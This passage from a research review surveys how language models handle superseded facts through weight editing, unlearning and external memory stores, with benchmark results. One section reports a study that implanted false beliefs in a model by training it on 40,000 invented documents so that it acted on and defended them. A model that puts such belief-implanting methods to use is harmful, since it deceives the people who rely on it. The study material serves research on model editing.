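Multiplying W′ by k gives v + (v* − v) = v*. For any other key k′, the output shifts by (v* − v) multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k). The output therefore stays the same for a key at right angles to k and shifts by almost the full v* − v for a key almost identical to k. Practical editing methods add terms that protect unrelated facts. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts the change to directions that those facts don't use.

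This protection doesn't help with the past answer, because questions about Toronto in 2020 and Toronto in 2024 produce nearly the same key. Huang and colleagues compared the model's internal states at the subject's last word under the two kinds of prompt. In layers 4 to 8, the states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. If the keys are that similar and equally long, the 2020 question gets at least 97% of the change meant for the 2024 question. When the date comes after the subject, the two keys are identical, because the model reads left to right and hasn't reached the date yet.

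In a further test on 100 facts, Huang and colleagues took a value optimised only for the new answer and inserted it at the subject's position, without changing any weights. The model then succeeded on 100% of questions about the present, but its success rate on questions about the past fell from 92% to 2%.

### The first benchmark for past answers

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say in *History Matters* that they were the first to make the past answer part of the editing task. They distinguish correcting a model's mistake from updating a fact that has changed in the world, much as logicians distinguish revision from update. Earlier editing methods treated both as replacement.

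Their notation adds a start and an end to each fact, giving (s, r, o, tₛ, tᵤ). An edit is then

(s, r, o, tₛ, tᵤ) → (s, r, o*, tₛ*, tᵤ*)

For example, (US, president, Biden, 2021, –) supersedes (US, president, Trump, 2017, 2021). The end date is blank because the fact still holds. If o and o* are the same, the edit only extends the period in which the fact holds. The edited model should give o* for the present and o for any time between tₛ and tᵤ.

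The benchmark, ATOKE, contains 8,820 chains of such facts in 13 relations, dated by year. Yin and colleagues started with 169,996 chains from the knowledge base YAGO and kept those that fitted the existing knowledge of the model GPT-J. Each chain begins with the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall, so a wrong answer about that fact after an edit is good evidence that the edit caused the error. Each chain ends with an invented future fact, so that the benchmark will still contain something new for later models.

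The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-J answered correctly after one edit. ROME, MEMIT and MEND are existing editing methods, and METO is the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose.

| Editor | Present, with years | Present, "current" | Past, with years | Past, "previous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEND | 80.47 | 32.46 | 1.73 | 0.68 |
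| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 78.88 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 74.07 | 30.31 | 24.32 |
| MEND with METO | 83.26 | 25.41 | 30.14 | 30.17 |

After a ROME edit, the model answers questions about the present almost perfectly but loses the past answer. Earlier benchmarks asked only about the present, so they would have missed this loss. The edits included the dates, but that was not enough to protect the old fact.

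METO first queries the model for its current answer. It then edits both the old and the new fact into the weights, each with its dates, and also trains the model to predict the dates from the fact, for example by making "2017 to 2021" a more likely continuation of "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from". This raised accuracy on questions about the past to between 20% and 30%, but lowered MEMIT's accuracy on questions about the present by 13 points. When Yin and colleagues edited the same fact several times in a row and then tested the model on every earlier answer, METO raised MEMIT's accuracy from 0.27% to 21.93%. Even with these gains, the model still got most historical questions wrong.

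### One stored value for both answers

METO writes two values for nearly the same key, so the two edits compete. PRISM Edit (Huang et al., July 2026) writes a single value and relies on the model's processing of dates to turn that value into different answers.

Their tracing suggests how this can work. In Llama 3, information about the date reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, mostly through attention in layers 5 to 15. Information about the subject arrives at around layer 16. There, the model's states for the old and new dates become more alike because the subject is the same. They diverge again in the upper layers, where the date seems to determine which answer the model draws from what it retrieved about the subject. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) independently supports this by identifying attention components whose strength affects which year's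 answer a model gives.

PRISM Edit starts from the value v₀ that the layer already returns and searches for a change δ that minimises

L_new + 2L_old + 2L_bare + Ω(δ)

Each L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. L_new is for a question dated after the change, where the right answer is "Olivia Chow". L_old is for a question dated before it, where the right answer is "John Tory". L_bare is for a question with no date, which should get the current answer. Ω limits side effects. The result, v* = v₀ + δ, goes into the weights the same way as an ordinary edit.

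The training objective needs a separate term for undated questions. In a trial on 100 facts, leaving this term out reduced accuracy on undated questions from around 70–78% to 36–45%. This matters because people seldom date their questions about the present.

To check that the model was using the dates, Huang and colleagues cut the attention link between the last position and the words that express the date. Cutting it in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of facts for which the model got both dated answers right from 74% to 23%, while undated questions stayed at 76%. Cutting it in layers 9 to 15, which include the peak of the information flow they had traced, changed nothing. The model evidently needs the link only in the earlier layers, so tracing where information flows is an imperfect guide to what the model depends on.

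### Results on TimeConflict

Huang and colleagues also built a benchmark, TimeConflict, from the public database Wikidata. It has 22,708 records across 24 relations, with dates to the day. In each record, one object replaced another after 1 January 2023. To prevent a model from scoring well on facts it had already seen in training, a second version swaps the real successor for a random one. For example, Toronto's new head of government becomes Thomas Müller. Employers, positions held and sports teams make up about 72% of the records.

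The main experiment made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the version with real successors.

| Editor | Dated after the change | No date | Dated before the change | Both dated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| METO | 30.5 | 20.4 | 39.7 | 13.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 34.1 | 49.6 | 19.4 |
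| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 37.4 |

PRISM Edit is clearly ahead, but the edited model still got at least one of the two dated questions wrong for more than 60% of the facts (last column). With random successors, PRISM Edit got both right for 22.8% of the facts and AlphaEdit for 6.5%. Both methods did much better on older test facts to which the researchers had added dates, where PRISM Edit reached 82.4% and AlphaEdit 46.8%.

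ROME scored 0% in every column, below the unedited model, although it had learned almost every new fact in *History Matters*. *History Matters* made one edit at a time, which suits ROME. Here, a thousand edits in succession probably damaged the model generally, so we can learn little about dates from this result.

The unedited model gave only 15.7% of the past answers correctly. PRISM Edit therefore added most of the past answers that the model later got right, rather than preserving them. It needs the old answer and its dates as input, so someone must keep a dated record outside the model.

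Huang and colleagues go too far in arguing that the keys are too similar for any editor to write separate answers for two dates at this point in the network. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves a gap about a quarter as long as the keys themselves. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit treated the old and new facts as two separate edits and got both right for 95.3% of the TimeConflict facts, compared with 97.7% for PRISM Edit. PRISM Edit had a larger advantage on GPT-J when the questions were reworded or undated. AlphaEdit scored 62.8% on reworded questions about the present and 48.0% on undated questions, while PRISM Edit scored 92.3% and 91.2%.

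Rewording matters even more for GRACE, an editor that leaves the weights unchanged and looks up stored values when an input matches a saved one. On Llama 3 it got both dated answers right for 93.5% of the TimeConflict facts, far more than PRISM Edit, but on reworded questions it did no better than the unedited model.

Much of PRISM Edit's remaining error comes from the last step, writing the value v* into the weights. Huang and colleagues examined 26 facts on which the method had failed, and in 25 of them v* worked when they inserted it directly. Writing it into the weights alongside 99 other edits may have spoiled it. In the failed edits, only 26.9% of the new answers survived, compared with 69.2% of the old ones, but a system that has to act in the present needs the new answer more.

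The experiments dated facts only by year, although the benchmark gives exact days. "Who led Toronto in 2023?" has no single right answer, and a question about March 2023 falls between Tory's term and Chow's. The tests also covered only two answers per fact, so nobody knows how many past holders one stored value can encode.

### What unlearning means

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specified training data. By that definition, whether a model that fails 98% of historical questions after an ordinary edit has unlearned the old fact depends on what it would have answered if it had not been trained on that data.

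Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and Train(D) the model that results from training on D. Training involves chance, so Train(D) is a probability distribution over models. Exact unlearning requires

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

In words, the updated model should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without F. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) traces this standard to early work prompted by privacy law. One early technique split the training data into parts, so that a deletion required retraining on only one of them. Even partial retraining takes too much computation for models with billions of weights, so most current work aims for approximate unlearning, in which the distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ.

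A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about one person's data. If X is the unlearned model and Y the retrained one, then for every set of outcomes S,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with X and Y exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one model than under the other.

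This definition, like the two-histories test for supersession, compares a system with one that has a different past, but it also requires the two to match on historical questions.

| What to test | Superseded fact | Unlearned fact |
|---|---|---|
| Model to compare with | One with the same present fact but a different old one | One retrained without the data |
| Present question | The new answer from both models | Whatever the retrained model answers |
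| Historical question | The old answer, with its dates | Failure, unless the remaining data supplies the answer |
| Historical question after rewording or further training | Still the old answer | Still whatever the retrained model answers |

The exception in the third row matters if, for example, F is one newspaper's articles about Tory and an encyclopedia in the remaining data also names him as mayor. The retrained model could still answer that he was mayor, so an unlearned model that couldn't would fail the definition. Yoon and colleagues similarly point out that a model that refuses every question on a subject gets a perfect score if the test counts missing answers, even though a retrained model might well give a partly correct answer.

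A model can also learn more from data than the facts the data contains. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. Blocking the answers to those problems would not remove any general mathematical skill the model gained from them. The model should keep that skill only to the extent that a model retrained without the solutions would have it.

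### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Many methods described as unlearning do not aim to remove what a model has learned. *SoK*, a review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by whether they try to remove knowledge from inside the model or only to suppress its effects on behaviour. Yoon and colleagues distinguish more finely between methods that make certain outputs less likely, methods that scramble the model's internal states on a topic, methods that train it to refuse, and methods that filter the output and leave the weights unchanged. They put knowledge editing on the same list because it redirects an answer without removing the influence of the data behind the old one.

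Recent evidence suggests that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) concludes that models treated with existing methods still contain a substantial amount of the knowledge they should have lost. It proposes a method that targets the layers where most of this knowledge seems to be, and reports more thorough removal on four benchmarks. Yoon and colleagues cite several other studies in which supposedly forgotten material came back when a question was reworded or after ordinary later changes to the model.

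If the knowledge comes back, the method didn't remove it, provided that the later changes didn't supply it again. Failure to recover it is less conclusive, because the test may have been too weak. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find that reported results depend on how researchers define the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery. They also conclude that tests of a model alone cannot show that a fact is gone from a larger system, which may hold it in external memory or relearn it in a later update.

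The choice of benchmark can also hide the difference. The widely used TOFU benchmark compares the unlearned model with a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies using TOFU skipped that comparison and checked only whether the old answer was gone. WMDP measures whether a model does worse on questions about hazardous subjects. Reducing that performance is a sensible safety goal, but a low score doesn't show what a retrained model would have known.

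### Why suppression does not settle a fact's authority

An office might think suppression is enough if it only wants its assistant to stop using an old fact. Suppose it trained a model on its own documents in March, so that the model's weights encode Arden as the office's paper supplier. After switching to Brook, the office trains the model not to name Arden as a supplier.

The model now has nothing that marks Arden as a past supplier, so it can't answer historical questions or correct someone who assumes Arden is still a supplier. If later training weakens the suppression, the association returns in its original form, with Arden as a current supplier. A record marked as superseded would still show that it is out of date, even if someone retrieved it by accident.

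The model may also retain consequences of the old answer. The March documents probably mentioned the noon deadline many times, often without naming Arden. Suppressing the name would not remove what the model learned from those passages, so it could still tell staff to order before noon. Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty for forgetting. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

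### Which other beliefs should change

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that editing inherits this difficulty from the philosophy of belief revision. AGM needs an ordering of beliefs to decide which others to give up, and an edit doesn't provide one. The paper lists 12 open problems, several of which concern what the right result of an edit would be.

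A new fact often leaves several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Even an ordinary update can leave a gap. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the model still has no new address for the prime minister.

Another problem is that an editing method usually receives only a pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or explanation. A person who heard this would want to know whether someone had moved the tower, built a copy or made a mistake. The answer determines what else should change, and whether the old location is still correct for the past.

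Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that an edit could revise. A model trained on text by many people may imitate different people in different contexts, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a model to revise its beliefs, because the training data doesn't change while the model learns. A few more steps of the same training may therefore change one answer without leading the model to revise related beliefs.

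To measure the problem precisely, they built a small artificial world in which the right consequences are known. They took people and other subjects from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. For example, where a person studied affects their probable occupation. They then trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of sentences about this world. They gave the same data and edits to a Bayesian model, which revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory, and used its answers as the standard.

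If u is a possible place of study and d an occupation, the Bayesian model computes

P(d) = Σ P(d | u) P(u)

where the sum runs over all places of study. Suppose that 70% of the people who attended one school are architects, and 10% of those who attended another. If the evidence gives a 95% chance that Green went to the first school and 5% that he went to the second, the chance that he is an architect is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 67%. An edit that reverses the two schools should reduce it to 13%.

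The language model didn't make this kind of adjustment. It gave the right answer about the edited fact in 100% of cases. When the edit should also have changed a dependent answer, the model was right in 1% of cases, compared with 97% before the edit, presumably because it kept its old answer. It also often assigned different probabilities to a newly learned sentence and to the claim that the sentence is true.

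The experiment used one editing method on a very small model that was poor at basic logic even before the edits. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. But the test was unusually fair, because it compared the model with exact probabilities rather than with anyone's opinion of what should follow.

Later work suggests that some failures come from the choice of facts to edit. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, point out that many benchmarks insert absurd facts, such as moving the UK from Europe to Oceania. A model edited this way has no good answer when asked who might win the next European football championship. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on edits that contradicted well-documented facts, the model answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly.

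The benchmark uses invented but plausible events from 2030 to 2035, which don't contradict what the model knows. Some questions require a chain of about three facts, and others are about the consequences of events. The training method combines invented news articles with pairs of good and bad answers, and it improved accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods. When a fact has changed, the bad answers include the outdated one, along with made-up answers and needless refusals. This may work well for questions about the present, but it trains the model to reject a formerly true answer in the same way as a made-up one.

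### Whether edited models act on the new fact

Answering a question about a new fact is easier than using the fact in a task that doesn't mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closest to testing this. They taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B and then set it practical tasks. For example, after learning that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven.

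The study compared three ways of introducing a false fact to a model. AlphaEdit performed poorly on the study's tasks, and often established one part of the false story without the rest. Putting the fact in the prompt worked well on practical tasks, but the model usually abandoned the belief when someone challenged it. The third method trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. The resulting models generally acted on the false fact and defended it in debate, unless it contradicted basic knowledge, as with a false law of gravity.

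This method also partly addresses the objection about missing context. The documents described a whole situation in which the fact was true, including some of the fact's consequences, so the model didn't have to work out all of them from one sentence. However, someone had to decide on those consequences and write them down first.

A belief that survives direct challenge may be hard to withdraw when the fact changes again, which could be a problem for facts that change often. An office also can't produce 40,000 documents every time it switches suppliers. Slocum and colleagues used claims that had never been true, so the model had no correct past answer to keep.

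*History Matters* and *PRISM Edit*, by contrast, test past answers, but they don't give the edited model a task or check whether it resists a stale premise. In a fuller test, researchers might edit a model to reflect that Chow succeeded Tory as mayor, then ask it to arrange the reopening of a library that Tory opened in 2019. The model would have to address the invitation to Chow, credit Tory in the speech, and avoid using anything that was true only because Tory was mayor.

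## Tests of memory stores that mark records as superseded

A store outside the model avoids the main difficulty of editing weights, because an old fact and its replacement can have separate records, each with its own date and status. Something still has to decide which record replaces which, and the model has to act on the right one.

### When to settle the current value

In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) sort memory designs by when the system determines which value is current and whether it keeps the old one. The table shows what each design would hold on 11 May, the day after the office switched to Brook.

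| Design | Settles the current value | What it holds on 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only archive | When a question arrives | The messages about Arden and Brook, with neither marked as current |
| Overwriting store, such as Mem0 | When new information arrives | Brook only |
| Zep | When new information arrives | Brook, and Arden with its start and end dates |
| Provenant Memory | When new information arrives | Brook, with a link to Arden as the value it superseded |

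With an archive, the model that answers questions has to make the choice again each time, and may not always choose the same way. In Mem0, a language model decides whether to add, update or delete a record for each new fact. Once Brook has overwritten Arden, the store can't show who the supplier was in April, and nobody can undo a mistaken change.

Zep stores facts as a graph and dates them much as a bitemporal database does. When a new fact replaces an old one, Zep closes the old fact's period but keeps the record. According to Qin and Lu, Zep resolves conflicts by date, so it can't leave them unresolved, and it has no operation for reopening a fact that it closed by mistake.

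Settling values on arrival uses more tokens at first. In Qin and Lu's tests, extracting the facts from about 48 conversations took around 157,000 tokens, and each later question needed about 2,300 fewer. The tokens saved make up for the extraction after roughly 70 questions. An office assistant might receive that many in a few weeks, but an occasional user might never ask that many.

### How Provenant Memory replaces and restores a value

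Provenant Memory is Qin and Lu's own system. A language model turns each message into facts that have a key, such as "paper supplier", and a value, such as "Brook". For each fact, the model picks an operation that relates the fact to the current value, and ordinary code carries out the operation. In all but the last two rows of the table, Arden is the current value before the message.

| Operation | Example | Current value afterwards | The other value |
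|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | "We switched to Brook today" | Brook | Arden, superseded |
| Reject | "It was never Arden, it was always Brook" | Brook | Arden, contradicted |
| Contest | A colleague names Brook, with nothing to show who is right | Arden, flagged as contested | Brook, kept as an alternative |
| Resolve (after a contest) | The office manager confirms that it is Brook | Brook | Arden, contradicted |
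| Revoke (after an accept) | "Ignore the message about Brook" | Arden | Brook, revoked |

A sixth operation changes no values and records the message as further support for the current value. With separate accept and reject operations, the store can distinguish a change in the world from the correction of a mistake, which a single "update" command can't do.

Qin and Lu illustrate restoration with a client's budget:

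1. A message puts the budget at $30,000. The store makes this the current value and links it to the message.
2. A later message raises the budget to $50,000, and the model picks "accept". The store makes $50,000 current, marks $30,000 as superseded, closes its period and adds a link from the new value to the old one.
3. A week later, the user says that the $50,000 figure was an error but doesn't repeat the earlier figure. The model picks "revoke". The store marks $50,000 as revoked, adds a tombstone, follows the link back to $30,000 and reopens its period.

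The last step depends on the link. A store that overwrites old values would have lost the $30,000. An archive would still have it, perhaps among many other amounts, but nothing would identify it as the figure that $50,000 replaced. If the user retracts two values in a row, the linked store goes back two steps.

Automatically restoring the earlier record is right when the later one was an error, but not every time a record is withdrawn. If the manager ends the £800 approval rule that replaced the £500 one, the £500 rule should stay out of force, but the "revoke" operation would restore it. A store for instructions would need a separate operation that ends a rule without restoring the one before it.

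### Stale answers in ordinary conversations

Qin and Lu tested the system on 78 questions about facts that had changed, taken from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. In one example, a runner's best time for 5 km improved from 27:12 to 25:50. A small model with 4 billion weights answered the questions. For comparison, they also ran MemoryOS, which in this test worked as an archive that retrieves past conversations.

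| Method | Correct answers | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| Provenant Memory, retrieving old messages | 69.2% | 23.6% |
| The same, dropping superseded messages | 65.4% | 10.9% |
| Provenant Memory, using only values settled on arrival | 52.6% | 33.3% |

The main reported result, a fall in stale answers from 19.4% to 10.9%, compares two different systems. Within Provenant Memory, dropping superseded messages reduced stale answers from 13 to 6 on the 55 questions that could reveal one. It also removed some messages the model needed, so correct answers fell from 54 to 51 out of 78.

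After receiving a question, the system retrieved 12 messages and looked for similar pairs with different dates. It used the model to check whether the two messages in a pair gave different values for the same thing, and if so, it dropped the earlier one. Because the system did this at question time, the result isn't evidence for settling values when messages arrive.

Settling values on arrival did worst, mainly because the model extracting facts missed changes that people mentioned in passing. In one history, an amount rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the model recorded neither figure. Using a larger model to extract facts raised correct answers to 61.5% and reduced stale answers to 20.4%. But that model assigned 20,141 facts to 18,050 keys, so an old value and its replacement often had different keys, and both stayed marked as current.

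Dropping older messages can also cause wrong answers to questions that depend on all of them. Answering "How many films have I watched?" requires the messages about every film, but each new film looks like an update to the last. When Qin and Lu applied the method to all 500 LongMemEval questions, overall accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%.

### Repeated changes and mistaken updates

Settling values as messages arrived worked much better when the messages had a fixed form. In 140 simulated cases, an object moved up to eight times while four other objects also moved, and the model had to identify the first object's current location. The archive gave the model the ten messages most similar to the question.

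| Number of moves | Settled on arrival | Archive | Archive with numbered messages | The object's moves in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% |

The archive almost always retrieved the right messages, but it sorted them by similarity, and the model could not tell which came last. When the same model saw only that object's moves, in chronological order, it usually answered correctly even with eight old locations (final column). Much of the gap between 100% and 25% therefore came from how the archive presented its records. A larger model helped only a little, reaching 33.6% after eight moves.

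The next experiment tested recovery from a mistaken update. A message wrongly reported that an object had moved, and a later message withdrew the report without repeating the original location. Provenant Memory restored the original location in 100% of cases, compared with 0% when Qin and Lu made the same system delete old values. This result is almost true by definition, since a store can't restore a location after deleting its only copy.

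The archive recovered the original location in 97.9% of cases when the withdrawal followed immediately, and in 92.0% after 32 unrelated events. Zep's graph still contained the original location every time but never restored it, because Zep stored the withdrawal as one more fact. Keeping a record does little for recovery unless the program or the model can detect when to return to it.

When two reports disagreed and there was no reason to prefer either, Provenant Memory recorded a conflict in all 140 cases. After a later check resolved the conflict, 97.9% of its answers were correct. The archive's model detected the conflict almost as often, but only 57.1% of its answers were correct after the check.

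The strongest evidence for deciding which value is current when a fact arrives comes from questions that combine several facts. Qin and Lu used a benchmark that feeds a system hundreds or thousands of invented facts, many of which override earlier ones. On questions about a single fact in the shortest stream, a plain list with numbered entries did about as well as Provenant Memory (94% against 95%). On questions that required a chain of facts, the list scored 14% against 41%. The model reading the list had to find the current value at each step, and one mistake could make the answer wrong. In the longest stream, however, the scores were 8% and 11%, too close to distinguish with 100 questions.

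### Following a change to its consequences

In these tests, Provenant Memory linked the versions of a fact to each other and to their evidence, but not to conclusions drawn from the fact. If the assistant had stored the noon deadline under its own key, the deadline would still have been marked as current after the switch to Brook.

*PACMI* uses "supports" links to connect memories to the claims that rest on them, and "used-by" links to connect claims to the decisions that relied on them. Each memory has one of four states, which raise or lower its rank when the program chooses what to show the model.

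| State | Office example | Change in score for a present question |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Brook delivers on Tuesdays | +0.12 |
| Needs-verification | Paper orders close at noon | +0.04 |
| Historical-only | The decision to remind staff at half past eleven | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Arden supplies the paper | −0.22 |

When the message about Brook arrives, a language model compares it with the stored memories and identifies the Arden record as the one the message replaces. The program marks that record as superseded and follows its links. It marks the noon deadline as needing verification because a "supports" link leads there, and the reminder as historical-only because a "used-by" link leads there from the deadline. If several paths reach the same memory, the program assigns it the resulting state that is lowest in the table. The note about Brook's deliveries stays active because no link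 from Arden leads to it, no matter how similar the wording is.

For a historical question, the program ranks superseded and historical-only records higher. The Arden record therefore ranks low for "Who is our supplier?" and high for "Who was it in April?".

This is a simplified form of truth maintenance. Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI would mark the noon deadline for verification even if Brook's terms gave a second reason for it, because the rule depends only on whether a link leads to the deadline. This has little effect here, since a memory marked for verification loses only 0.08 of its score.

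The test of PACMI used 100 invented cases, each with six old memories, one new message and three questions: one about the present, one about the past and one with a stale premise. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, and the best alternative, a store that links related notes, made 29. The whole difference came from the stale-premise questions. A system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, because it had often erased the earlier value.

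Most of PACMI's advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something out of date and, if so, gives the model the old and current facts. Without this step, errors on the 100 stale-premise questions rose from 3 to 50. Removing propagation along the links raised errors on all 300 questions from 3 to 11, an increase just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). With so few memories, the model nearly always saw the new message and could often work out the consequences itself. Propagation might matter more in a store with thousands of memories, but this experiment can't show that.

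The researchers also supplied the links by hand, and every case had the same chain of two. The results show what a program can do once it has the right links, but not whether it could find those links in ordinary messages or how often it would demote a memory that should have stayed active.

### Status markers and the actions that follow

CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside the STALE benchmark, has to work out the consequences of a change on its own. It sorts memories into a fixed set of subjects, such as health and daily routine. When a message arrives, a language model reviews old memories on the same subject and on others that the change might affect, then decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it or treat the matter as unresolved. After the user breaks a leg, for example, CUPMem could mark the cycling commute as stale and the current way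 of getting to work as unknown. When a question arrives, the model can rely on active memories but can use stale ones only as history. If the current value is unknown, it must not fall back on an old one.

GPT-4o mini answered 68.0% of the STALE questions correctly with CUPMem and 8.7% without it. Of the five existing stores that ran on the same model, only LightMem beat 8.7%, with a score of 17.8%. Mem0 scored 8.3% and Zep 6.0%. A validity interval protects against a stale fact only if something closes the interval, and in STALE the user never says that the old fact has ended.

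For direct conflicts, CUPMem recognised the outdated fact in 91% of cases and rejected a stale premise in 78%, but it acted on the change in 32%. GPT-4o mini on its own acted correctly in 11% of these cases, so the markers helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71% without any memory store, which suggests that CUPMem's weak underlying model was part of the problem. Running CUPMem on a stronger model would test this. For now, CUPMem's overall score is a poor guide to how often an agent would act correctly.

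### Notes that an agent keeps for itself

An agent that rewrites its own notes after each conversation is also, in effect, using an overwriting store. Patel (2026) tested this in *Supersede* on the same 78 LongMemEval questions. The agent read one conversation at a time, kept notes of at most 300 characters and had to answer from the notes alone. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full text and 77% with its own notes. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 82% and 63%.

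The "full text" in this comparison consisted of only about two conversations per question, chosen because they contained the evidence. The 92% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could track changes through a long history.

The gap also combines two problems, mishandling changed facts and losing facts altogether. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Notes of only two or three sentences could easily lose an unchanged fact too. Separating the two problems would require asking about changed and unchanged facts under the same length limit.

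On 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to 48. It stayed at 28% when Patel raised the limit to about 7,150 characters, but 25 questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the extra space.

Training may help. Patel trained a model with 3 billion weights on artificial conversations, rewarding it when it answered with the current value. In a single training run, its correct answers on the real conversations rose from 7 to 13 (9.0% to 16.7%). The method can also penalise stale answers, but this run did not, so the model may have learned to keep better notes in general.

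### Correct memories that agents did not use

An agent can have the correct record in its context window and still act wrongly. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures how often agents use what they retrieve. In one kind of task, a customer and the agent agree on a refund, but the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. The amount changes in a second conversation, and the agent has to pay the refund in a third. The test counts only what the agent does with its tools, so the agent gets no credit for just stating the right amount.

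GPT-4.1 mini retrieved the latest value in 55 attempts at tasks of this kind, across customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. The agent acted on that value in 30 attempts and ignored it in the other 25 (45%). The true rate of ignoring it is probably somewhat lower, because a person who checked 100 of the automatic judgements disagreed with seven, and in all seven the agent had used a value that the program had counted as ignored. The store in this test returned old and new values together without marking which was current, and the agent sometimes picked the old one.

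Stores that overwrote old values avoided this conflict. Across three models, agents succeeded in 70% to 100% of the tasks with an overwriting store, and in 30% to 95% with one that retrieved old conversations. When Mishra and Mishra combined a list of current facts with retrieval, GPT-4.1 mini did worse than with the list alone, because retrieval brought back the old values. So keeping superseded records is safe only if the store marks them or leaves them out when a task depends on the present value.

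Ignoring a remembered value can be reasonable. In a smaller trial with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent quoted the new refund amount correctly but sometimes refused to pay it. It said the amount came only from its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim, and asked for a supervisor's approval. The test counted this as a failure, but a customer's claim may not be enough to authorise a refund.

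### Repairing a record before acting on it

Retrieval usually selects records because they resemble the task, which says little about whether they affect what the agent will do. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, start from the action instead. In their example, a coding agent plans to overwrite a shared branch of a project, because a stored note says that the branch is unprotected. The project has since banned this. StateWise steps in before the agent acts:

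1. It leaves out or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the planned action changes, that record influences the decision.
2. It checks whether each influential record still holds. It can look up the branch's protection in the project, but it has to ask the developer about the developer's own intentions.
3. It saves any correction as the current record and keeps the old one as history.
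4. The agent plans again, and a separate check approves or stops the new plan.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks, some of which the agent was supposed to refuse. The main results used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Record behind the action | Correct and safe outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

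Removing the wrong record made the agent much safer but hardly more successful, because the agent still lacked the information it needed. This is good evidence for replacing a bad record instead of just deleting it. However, StateWise with a wrong record did better than the ordinary agent with a correct one, so some of StateWise's benefit must come from the extra planning and checking.

StateWise's corrections lasted from one task to the next. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and the workspace after each task and kept only the memory store. StateWise completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly, while an agent with the same wrong record but no repair completed 1.0%.

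Each test contained only one faulty record, which suits a method that changes records one at a time. If the noon deadline appeared both in a note and in a saved reminder, leaving out either one alone might not change the plan, and StateWise could classify both as irrelevant. The procedure also starts only when the agent proposes an action, so an outdated ban that leads the agent to do nothing might never trigger a check. The developers who answered questions were also simulated, and real developers may be slower, vaguer or wrong.

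Peng and colleagues also searched 100 coding sessions from real use and found 40 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence against it, with consequences such as a failed task or a correction from the user. A language model picked out the first candidates, so the count is rough.

### Errors made while storing a change

All these systems rely on a language model to decide what a message changes, and a good design can't make up for a missed update. In Qin and Lu's recovery test, Mem0 adopted the new location in 8.6% of cases. In their stream of invented facts, it gave stale answers to 44% to 59% of the questions that could reveal one, the highest rate of any store they tested at every stream length. The overwriting stores that Mishra and Mishra built did well, so Mem0's poor results probably come more from missed updates than from overwriting. Zep was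 just as sensitive to its language model. On the shortest stream, its accuracy on single facts rose from 15% to 77% when a larger model extracted the facts.

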